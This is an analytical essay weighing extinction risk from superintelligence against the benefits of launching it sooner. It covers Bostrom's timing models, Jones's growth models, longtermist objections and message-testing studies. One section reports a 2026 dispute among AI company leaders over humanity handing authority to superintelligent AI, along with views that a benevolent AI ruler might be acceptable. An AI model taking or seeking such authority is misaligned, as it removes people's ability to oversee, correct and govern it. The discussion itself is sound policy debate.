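Bostrom then adds three complications. Discounting later years by 3% a year favours waiting, because the centuries that AI might add count for less, while an early death is still nearly as great a loss. Assuming that life improves after the launch favours hurrying. Diminishing value, the idea that ten more years matter less to someone who has already had a thousand, favours waiting again. The table shows the best delay when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds to them.

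| What the model includes | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and safety progress | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even with everything in the last row, the remaining risk at launch is about one in five, unless it started lower. If it starts at 50%, someone who follows this model would wait more than eight years for a safer AI and then launch it with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

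These delays are probably too short, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions. A death rate of 2.5% a year means more than 200 million deaths annually, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The constant rate gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it greatly overstates deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today are fairly young. If we put 0.75% into his basic formula, the best delay for an initial risk of 20% rises from eight months to about eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The delay would be somewhat shorter if we allowed for people aging. The 97% figure doesn't change, because it depends only on how long people live.

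Bostrom's more elaborate models distinguish the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and then much more slowly. The best pause is often between a few months and a little over a year, though it can exceed six years if the system starts out very dangerous. In many of these examples, reaching the capability sooner would also be better. If researchers can run informative tests, they should launch early when the system keeps passing and hold back when it fails.

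This leads to his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause before using it widely. The advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress at the end, and the rates of that progress are assumptions. It also needs developers who will stop when they are closest to succeeding. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are only months apart, which leaves little room for one of them to pause alone.

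### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom leaves out future generations, along with more exotic matters such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". One reason is that a badly run pause could make things worse by pushing development into secret military programmes, becoming a permanent ban, or letting computing power accumulate until AI advances in a sudden jump.

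In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also denied that the simple model makes a 97% risk "acceptable", since it shows only when life expectancy goes up. But the paper's table of these limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so that reading is understandable.

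The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the disclaimer a "deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing this half of the analysis now and leaving the half about future generations for later, when it may be too late to matter. Bostrom's defence, that he is working out one moral view at a time, is reasonable for a philosopher. But the parts most likely to reach a politician are the slogan and the surgery comparison, and both leave out the condition "if only people now alive matter".

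### Why Jones's answer depends on the value of wealth

Bostrom's argument is mainly about longer lives. Jones (2023) starts with economic growth, asking in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction is worth taking to speed it up. Jones later modeled how much to spend on making AI safer.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI makes everyone permanently 10% richer, with a 1% chance of losing all future life. Using AI is therefore worth the risk until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

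How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then stop after 40 years, when their consumption has risen 55-fold and they have taken a total extinction risk of 33%. If people are more averse to risk, with a coefficient of 2 instead of the 1 in logarithmic utility, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

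In a second version, AI carries a single risk of extinction when people first use it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The shape of the curve matters because it determines whether well-being has a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 (the middle column), it has one. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, no amount of money can make it worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth can't justify more than a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would take us part of the way to the ceiling anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. With logarithmic utility there is no ceiling, and enough money can make up for almost any risk.

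The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer life, which adds years instead of making each year richer. Jones assumes a 1% death rate and, in effect, a 1% discount rate, so the future loses 2% of its value each year. If AI halves the death rate, the future loses only 1.5% a year and is worth a third more in total. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, however risk-averse people are about money. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to a business audience, Jones (2025) put the acceptable risk at 33% with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" with more risk aversion, and about 25% if AI halves death rates. The "2% or less" fits a risk-aversion coefficient of 3, but his paper gives 4–5% for a coefficient of 2.

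Jones's simple version also assumes no growth without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower limits. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, they would accept a 45% risk under logarithmic utility, but only about 0.28% with a coefficient of 1.5 and about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2. The last two figures depend heavily on how they value life. Under their assumptions, people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be better than death. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. They also remark, more persuasively, that a few people may decide whether to deploy the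 technology, and that those people may be much less averse to risk than everyone else.

Caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because people in every later generation live longer and there are more of them. This increase holds only if the choice is now or never. Otherwise, someone who cares about all those generations would do better to wait for a safer AI, since later people could still have the long lives.

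### An illustration of what delay costs

How much safer does AI have to become to make a delay worthwhile? The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose 0.75% of people die each year, and everyone alive when AI goes well gets the same very long life. In a ten-year delay, about 7.5% of people now alive would die before the launch. Each of them loses what they would have lost if AI had killed everyone. For the living, then, the delay is worth it only if it cuts the risk of extinction by roughly 7.5 percentage points. (They should accept a bit less if the risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch.)

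If future generations together count for 99 times as much as the present one, extinction becomes a hundred times as bad, but the delay still deprives only people now alive of their chance of a long life. Reducing the risk by 0.075 percentage points is then enough to justify the delay. If ten more years of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, someone who counts only the living should oppose the delay and someone who counts future people this way should support it, even though they agree about how dangerous AI is and how much the delay would help.

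### Wanting the world to go on

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than long and pleasant lives. He wrote that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that the paper does discuss children, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

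That last answer is a large concession, because if people now alive want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates that wish, even on a view that counts only them. Another commenter pointed out that a person-affecting view can include such wishes if it counts people's goals as well as their experiences. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on a person-affecting view that measures how long and how well people live.

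Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. If you asked them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would take in order to live to 1,000, he expects they would call the question crazy rather than answer 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, though it fits Bostrom's own remark about the coin flip. Häggström also objects to overriding people's choices on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests, which he considers a kind of paternalism he can't support when everyone could die.

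Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the same discussion that no government reasons as if only the living mattered. He said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the present population, and often leave later generations with debts. He thought "benefit currently existing citizens" described their behaviour less badly than equal concern for everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that governments don't care about future people equally, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

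The illustration supports Habryka here. If a thousand more generations as large as ours would otherwise follow, and each future person counted only a tenth as much as a living person, extinction would still be about a hundred times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive considered alone.

### Who consents, and who gains

Surgeons ask for consent and risk only the patient's life, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström summarises his 2025 paper on the ethics of risking everything, which argues for informed consent. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks consent from a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He finds it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

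Kulveit had similarly complained that the analysis lets a utilitarian planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom answered that one can study the risks and benefits of an operation to inform the patient, whoever ought to decide. He also expected the real decision to come from processes that are "not morally optimal or maximally legitimate", and wanted to know how people might nudge them. The calculation could be useful for these reasons, but they don't settle whether a company may act on it without asking anyone. If most people would refuse the gamble, a higher average life expectancy isn't obviously a reason to impose it on them.

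The average also doesn't show who gains. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. He assumes they would get the treatments, but one reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If 1% of people got the extra centuries, the average would rise from 40 years to almost 54, and Bostrom's formula would allow a 25% risk of extinction, even though the other 99% would bear that risk and gain nothing.

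Another reader pointed to a note in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and for anyone who agrees with Parfit the first is worse still, because it probably leaves no survivors to carry on. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that certain death for some is more unequal than the same risk for all. Both points help to explain why the second option is so repugnant, but neither depends on the value of humanity's survival. Jones acknowledges making the same simplification. He notes that many people feel a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the death of 10% of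 the population, and that counting this could lower his limits.

### Whether AI would deliver such long lives

The 1,400-year figure comes from a death rate, not from evidence that AI could stop ageing. Bostrom told one commenter that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy could rise even at a high risk. Others thought it far too low, because people who could copy their minds into computers might live much longer.

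The simple model still allows a high risk of extinction even if people probably won't get 1,400 more years. Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a one-in-ten chance of giving them that long, and they otherwise get their usual 40. The average is still 176 years, so the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 77%. The doubt matters more if people discount the future. With Bostrom's 3% rate, the limit for launching now rather than never is already down to 44%, and the same doubt lowers it to about 7%. So the argument for accepting very high risks works only if people are fairly confident about the medicine or care about their lives centuries from now almost as much as about next year.

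People might also get longer lives without superintelligence. One commenter complained that the paper models the progress of AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely other medical research is to slow ageing in the next few decades. The paper does include a scenario in which death rates drop before the launch, and Bostrom says that waiting fifty years might make sense if we became confident that ageing was about to slow by 90%. He replied to the commenter that research on ageing has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would be hard to distribute worldwide. He may be right, but without a probability, readers can't tell how much the prospect of slower ageing should lengthen the delay.

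### Children and grandchildren

A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might still prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who can wait decades. Bostrom agrees, but points out that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who may not live to see a late launch. He thinks these concerns roughly cancel out. That seems right for relatives who are already alive, because his calculation includes them all.

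People usually care what happens to their families after they die. They save money for grandchildren who haven't been born, and most parents hope their children will outlive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how people respond to the risks of death and extinction, distinguishes the two on these grounds. In the model, people who aren't purely selfish can partly make up for their own death by having children, but they can't make up for extinction this way. A woman who dies at 80 while AI companies wait loses her chance of a very long life, but her family goes on, whereas if AI kills everyone, she loses her family as well.

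In the illustration, a ten-year delay is justified if it reduces the risk by at least 7.5 percentage points. Counting one future generation as much as the present one halves that threshold to 3.75 points, and counting two, for children and grandchildren not yet born, lowers it to 2.5. To reach 0.075 points, we would have to count 99 future generations, or about 2,500 years of descendants, which is far more than most people mean by concern for their grandchildren.

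A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ran a different test with Bostrom's basic model. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to eleven years away. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. If they would give up half, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case where the best choice in the model was to launch at all. Giving up a tenth of such a long life expectancy so that humanity can continue doesn't seem to require being a longtermist.

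Ordinary concern can therefore justify waiting when waiting makes AI much safer. If a ten-year delay cut the risk from 20% to 15%, caring about one further generation as much as their own would be enough for people to support it. If it cut the risk by only half a percentage point, they would have to care that much about fourteen further generations, or value humanity's survival just as highly for some other reason.

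## Catastrophes that leave people alive

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, the patient either dies or gets a much longer life. Advanced AI could have a third outcome, in which everyone survives under a government that nobody could ever remove. That would also be an existential catastrophe, but telling people that they could all die gives them no reason to worry about it.

*X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds a general argument on such cases. Its author used to think, like Nanda and Alexander, that the danger to people now alive was reason enough to work on existential risk. The author still thinks so about extinction, since eight billion deaths are very bad on any ordinary view, but not about other existential catastrophes, such as value lock-in (one set of values becoming permanent), irreversible technological regression, and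 any event that stops humanity from reaching technological maturity. The author would add gradual stagnation to this list. The post argues that we can't conceive of these as existential catastrophes without an idea of what humanity could otherwise have become, and that this idea makes sense only within longtermism.

The definition of existential risk does refer to humanity's potential, but someone who has never thought about that potential can still want to stop a dictator. You can also understand the idea without being a longtermist. You might agree that some event would prevent us from ever settling other planets, but not think that this matters much.

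One commenter suggested that preventing each of these outcomes would also help people alive today. Another replied that technological regression would be incredibly bad for people now alive, but so would many other things, and that preventing it becomes a much higher priority only if the long-term future matters too.

### Tyranny, lock-in, collapse and stagnation

Almost any moral view condemns a permanent tyranny that starts soon, because people now alive would live under it. The views differ on how much its permanence matters. If you count only people now alive, a tyranny that lasts a century is as bad as one that lasts a million years. Suppose a donor can either lower the chance of a century-long tyranny by two in a thousand or lower the chance of a permanent one by one in a thousand. Someone who counts only people now alive should choose the first option, while a longtermist should choose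 the second.

Most people would rather live under a dictator than die, so for people alive today, tyranny is usually a lesser disaster than extinction. But a longtermist may think the two are about equally bad, or that a cruel enough regime is worse.

You don't need the total view to care about people born under a permanent tyranny. Someone who shares Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people sees no loss if our descendants never exist, but can still object to a future full of miserable ones. It is harder to object on their behalf if their lives are worth living, because under a freer government different couples would have met and different people would have been born instead. For someone who is neutral in this way, preventing the tyranny might matter more than ensuring that humanity has a future at all.

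Value lock-in is harder to recognise as a disaster, because people who share the values won't mind. Many rulers of the slave-trading empires of 1700 would have welcomed the chance to make their values permanent. We can see why that would have been wrong because we think morality has improved since. We presumably make moral mistakes too, but most of the people who would suffer if we made them permanent haven't been born. To worry about this, you have to care about those people and doubt some of your own values.

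The commenter who went through the list thought that preventing an AI from locking in bad values was much the same problem as making AI safe, so the same work would also prevent extinction. Another commenter pointed out that a stable totalitarian government run by humans could also lock in its values. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners might help such a government, so technical safety work wouldn't be enough.

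In the case of irreversible regression, people alive today have an obvious reason to prevent the collapse, because it would take away their hospitals, harvests and electricity. They have much less reason to care whether humanity recovers in 300 years, in 3,000 or never. An archive that would help distant descendants rebuild industry is therefore worth little to them, but it could be one of the best investments for a longtermist.

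Stagnation at a comfortable level fits the post's argument best. Imagine that everyone reaches the standard of living people in Denmark have now, and that technology never advances again. If this happened soon, people alive today would lose the cures that later research might have given them, but neither they nor their grandchildren would lose anything if it happened in 2300. To call it a catastrophe, as Bostrom's classification does, you have to think it is bad for humanity to fall far short of what it could have achieved.

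The post also lists some projects that would make sense to a longtermist even if they did little to reduce near-term extinction risk, such as better institutions, ways for countries to cooperate, and space settlement. A commenter replied that most current longtermist projects require caring only about our grandchildren or great-grandchildren, and the rest only about the next thousand years or so, because nobody can plan for anything later. That is a good answer for ordinary reforms, whose effects fade, but it doesn't cover lock-in, where the fear is that a decision made this century could last much longer than a thousand years.

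### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill warned in 2022 that recruiting people through fear of death would lead them to neglect problems like bad values. He developed the point in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on how to improve the futures in which we survive. The first essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, distinguishes "Surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "Flourishing", which means making the future better if we do avoid them. MacAskill argues that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

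The calculation behind this is in a supplement by MacAskill and Trammell (2025), *The basic case for better futures*. They approximate the expected value of the future as a product:

**value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing**

Surviving is the probability that we avoid losing nearly all of the future's value this century. Flourishing is the future's expected value if we avoid that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best future we could achieve. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the future's expected value is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

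The table keeps Surviving at 80% and varies Flourishing. The numbers are illustrative, and the gains are in percentage points of the best possible future.

| Flourishing | Value of the future now | Gain if survival were certain | Gain if surviving futures were the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 72 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 72% | 18 | 8 |

More is at stake in Flourishing than in Surviving whenever Flourishing has the lower percentage, and MacAskill thinks it is much lower. Estimates of the risk of extinction this century run from about 1% to 16%, so we are already fairly likely to survive. But he thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people would have to aim for deliberately, and that we would probably achieve only a small fraction of what is possible.

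A grant can improve the future only slightly, so donors need to compare the value of small improvements. In the first row, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. Work on Flourishing could therefore cost up to eight times as much per percentage point and still be at least as good a use of money. MacAskill accepts that progress on Flourishing is probably harder, but he thinks fewer people are working on it, which should leave better opportunities.

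The argument depends on its estimate of Flourishing, which is mostly a moral judgement. Someone who thinks a future without war, poverty or serious disease would be nearly as good as any could be, and who expects us to reach it, might choose 90%, which would make survival matter more. To get 10%, you have to believe that a future most people would be delighted with could still lack most of what is valuable. You might believe this if you hold the total view and think a much larger civilisation was possible, or if you think people will overlook something of great moral importance, such as the welfare of digital minds.

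If only people now alive count, the model is of little use, because most of the value it measures would come after they die. So the case for better futures depends on a moral argument even more than the case for preventing extinction does. Agreement that extinction is bad doesn't settle whether Flourishing is at 10% or 90%.

### The debate of March 2025

Before the essays came out, the Effective Altruism Forum debated the same choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) gives the debate statement, that extra effort does more good by making our extinction less likely than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". In *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, the organisers invited users to mark their position on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement and explain it.

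A footnote defined "our" to include all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds. By this definition, "we" would survive even if AI killed every human being and built its own civilisation. One participant in the *Discussion Thread* concluded that existential risk from AI was almost entirely about the value of such futures, "even if all the humans die", and that the extinction of all intelligent life was mostly a risk from future wars. Anyone who had joined the movement because of Alexander's warning that AI might kill them would be surprised that the definition counts such a future as survival.

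Another participant doubted that the choice was so clear. This person wrote that human extinction is very hard to bring about, and that much of the everyday policy work on global catastrophes deals with threats that fall short of it.

David Manheim (2025) made the main practical objection in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* He argued that the long-term future is too complex, and the evidence too thin, for us to identify reliable ways to improve it, whereas work on existential risk has clearer places to intervene, such as biosecurity and AI safety. Others had the same doubt, and one participant noticed that the question of what anyone could do to make the future better "keeps on coming up" (EA Forum).

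Riche, another user, replied that Manheim had divided the two sides of the debate incorrectly. Riche argued that MacAskill had clarified that both sides concerned existential risks, and that making AI share good values was one of the most effective ways to improve the futures in which we survive. This answers Manheim's objection on AI safety. It also makes the debate less useful for deciding what to fund, because some of the same research helps on both sides. The objection still applies to work that only improves the future, such as efforts to make later generations wiser.

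### Handing decisions to AI

If humanity lost control of its future to AI, people might go on living comfortably for a very long time. In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether anyone wanted this.

Mills (2026) reported on the dispute for Axios on 25 November in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to her sources, some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agreed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. She explained the reasoning by analogy with self-driving cars. Once they are demonstrably safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so starts to look irrational or even unethical.

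Anthropic's spokesperson answered that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. Executives at other companies had already spoken out against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" a handover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

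Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called the first "a terrible idea" and described his view of the second as "mixed" (Constantin (2026), *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

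Axios stood by its report, which had quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". The report had also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the reply matched everything Amodei had said in public (Mowshowitz (2026), *Being Against Handoverism*). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought one could still reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

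Five days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and loosen them as safety methods improve. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

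The companies seem to agree that humans should stay in control, much as nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. But the meaning of extinction is fairly clear, at least while nobody proposes to replace us, whereas people can lose control by degrees. Amodei's line between governing and completing a task is clear for a cancer drug but less clear for an AI that allocates hospital beds or decides who gets a loan. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science. They could then lose control without anyone deciding to hand it over.

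Some people also think a handover could be good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. On Teslo's reading of a recent essay, Alexander goes further. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it fully shared their values, Alexander would rather let it "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". So although Alexander thought the danger of death was enough to make the case for reducing existential risk, he seems willing to accept a future that others would call an existential catastrophe.

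Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, opposes a handover but thinks much of the industry silently expects one. At a Harvard lecture, he said people agree that it is inevitable, not that it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)). Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover, and adds that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. This is one observer's impression, but even a much lower figure would be remarkable, since hardly any of those people would say they support extinction.

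The idea of humanity's potential doesn't settle whether handing control to a benevolent AI would be a catastrophe. If our potential consists of long, happy lives and great achievements, a good AI ruler might fulfil it better than we could. But if it includes governing ourselves, the AI would destroy it by taking power. The same question arises for someone who counts only people now alive. Bostrom's calculation measures how long and how well they live, so rule by a kind AI that cured ageing would count as a success, though a person who wants a say in how the world is run might disagree.

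Human control and survival can also conflict. Amodei wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to gain efficiency or security. He compared rule by AI with autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made faster decisions. Taken literally, his principle means we should refuse to let an AI govern even if AI rule would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. The employee Teslo met would presumably accept AI rule in that case, and so might many people who had been told only that everyone could die.

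Altman and Brockman's position also has a serious drawback. If nobody ever built superintelligence, people now alive would lose whatever cures and extra years it could have given them. On Bostrom's classification, never building it might even be an existential catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the companies may have to choose between a handover and not building superintelligent AI at all, because every other option he knows of is at least as bad as a handover. If he is right, people who agree that humans should stay in control may stop agreeing once they learn what they would have to give up.

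## Which messages persuade, and what campaigns have said

In 2022 Alexander and MacAskill disagreed about whether warning people that they could die would win over more of them than arguing for longtermism. Researchers have since tested messages like these, but they don't all measure the same thing. Someone can like a message without becoming more worried, and can be worried without supporting a law or signing a petition. Warnings of catastrophe do well when researchers measure whether people like a message, but much worse when they ask people what would make them act.

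### Liking a label

MacAskill relied partly on early tests by Rethink Priorities, a research group that surveys the public about ideas from effective altruism. In his comment under *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he listed the three most popular messages. One used COVID-19 to argue for preparing for pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another was that the risk in any one year might be small, but the odds of your children or grandchildren facing a disaster were "uncomfortably high". The third was about ensuring a good future for our children's children and their children.

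MacAskill concluded that the educated public responds about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The three messages don't clearly favour either side. All mention the future or our descendants, which Alexander would leave out, but two are mostly about danger. None mentions people living thousands of years from now or the possibility that everyone could die.

Rethink also compared names for the danger, and "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When it asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last. But that was before ChatGPT, and MacAskill didn't find the result very informative.

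Rethink Priorities ran three more studies for *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024). In one, about 2,100 American adults rated several ideas after seeing only their names, only descriptions, or both. Longtermism did poorly in all three versions, and people picked it as their least favourite idea most often.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults rated ideas and causes on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95, effective giving 5.65 and longtermism 4.75. From the ratings, Rethink estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism. Longtermism still scored above the middle of the scale, so on average people mildly liked it too.

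The comparison was a little unfair to longtermism. The Americans read that people who work on global catastrophic risk try to prevent pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and dangerous uses of technology. But the description of longtermism, as a view about influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", gave no example of what a longtermist would do. Rethink acknowledges that a different description might have done better.

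The third study suggests that people don't always dislike warnings of catastrophe. About 1,400 Americans read either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause. They generally liked the moderate descriptions more, but they liked both descriptions of pandemic preparedness equally, even though the more controversial one mentioned the possible "destruction of humanity". Perhaps the memory of COVID-19 made the warning seem less alarmist.

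People who follow these debates are not good at guessing the results. Rethink set up six prediction markets, and traders favoured the wrong outcome in four of them. For example, they expected British people to like effective altruism more than global catastrophic risk reduction. That supports MacAskill's advice to try several messages instead of choosing one by reasoning alone. Rethink adds that advocates shouldn't disguise their beliefs, and Lifland's complaint about the short pitch would be that it does so.

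### Dropping the word

Some people who fund and recruit for work on existential risk have stopped leading with longtermism. In 2023 Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, argued that longtermism isn't what divides people who work on existential risk from people who don't. She wanted recruiters to talk more about existential risk and technologies that could soon transform the world, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She thought her colleagues were using increasingly awkward language to keep calling everyone who shared their priorities a longtermist.

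*Longtermist causes is a tricky classification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports her. As AI safety and pandemic preparedness grew, many people joined who weren't much motivated by the long-term future.

Zabel is probably right about recruits. An engineer who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone doesn't need a view about the distant future to apply for a job reducing that risk. But Zabel's employer also had to divide its money among existential risk, global health and animal welfare, and on Lifland's and Todd's figures, that decision can depend on how much future people count.

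Open Philanthropy also renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". Under the new heading, it gave Rethink $88,240 to test "different branding strategies", according to Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*.

Taken literally, the new name describes a different aim, because it includes disasters from which humanity recovers. Someone who cares only about people alive today would try hard to prevent those disasters, while a longtermist would worry most about the chance that humanity never recovered. Both can work under the new name, which makes it useful for recruiting, but the name doesn't indicate which of these disasters the foundation would spend more to prevent.

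### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

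This helps Alexander, since his appeal doesn't seem to make people care less about those who are suffering now, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to put extinction first. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying that people "consistently prioritize current threats". Coleman and colleagues' lesson in expected value didn't change people's priorities either.

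An experiment on individuals can't show what happens in a parliament or a foundation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open the effects on funding and on what regulators attend to. A committee with one week for hearings has to choose between discrimination and extinction, even if a voter can worry about both at the same time.

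Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies avoid regulation differently, by flooding the debate with risks that might arise in the future. Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't refute him, but showing that he is right would require examples of laws that weren't passed or work that wasn't funded because officials were busy with extinction.

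### From worry to action

Getting people to say they are more worried is easy. Noah Wilson asked 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, to read one of four short texts about AI risk. After about three minutes of reading, 79% said they had become more concerned and about 80% more supportive of regulation. A story about humanity gradually losing control did best, but with 25 readers per text, the differences could easily be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group, and readers could guess what answer the researcher was hoping for.

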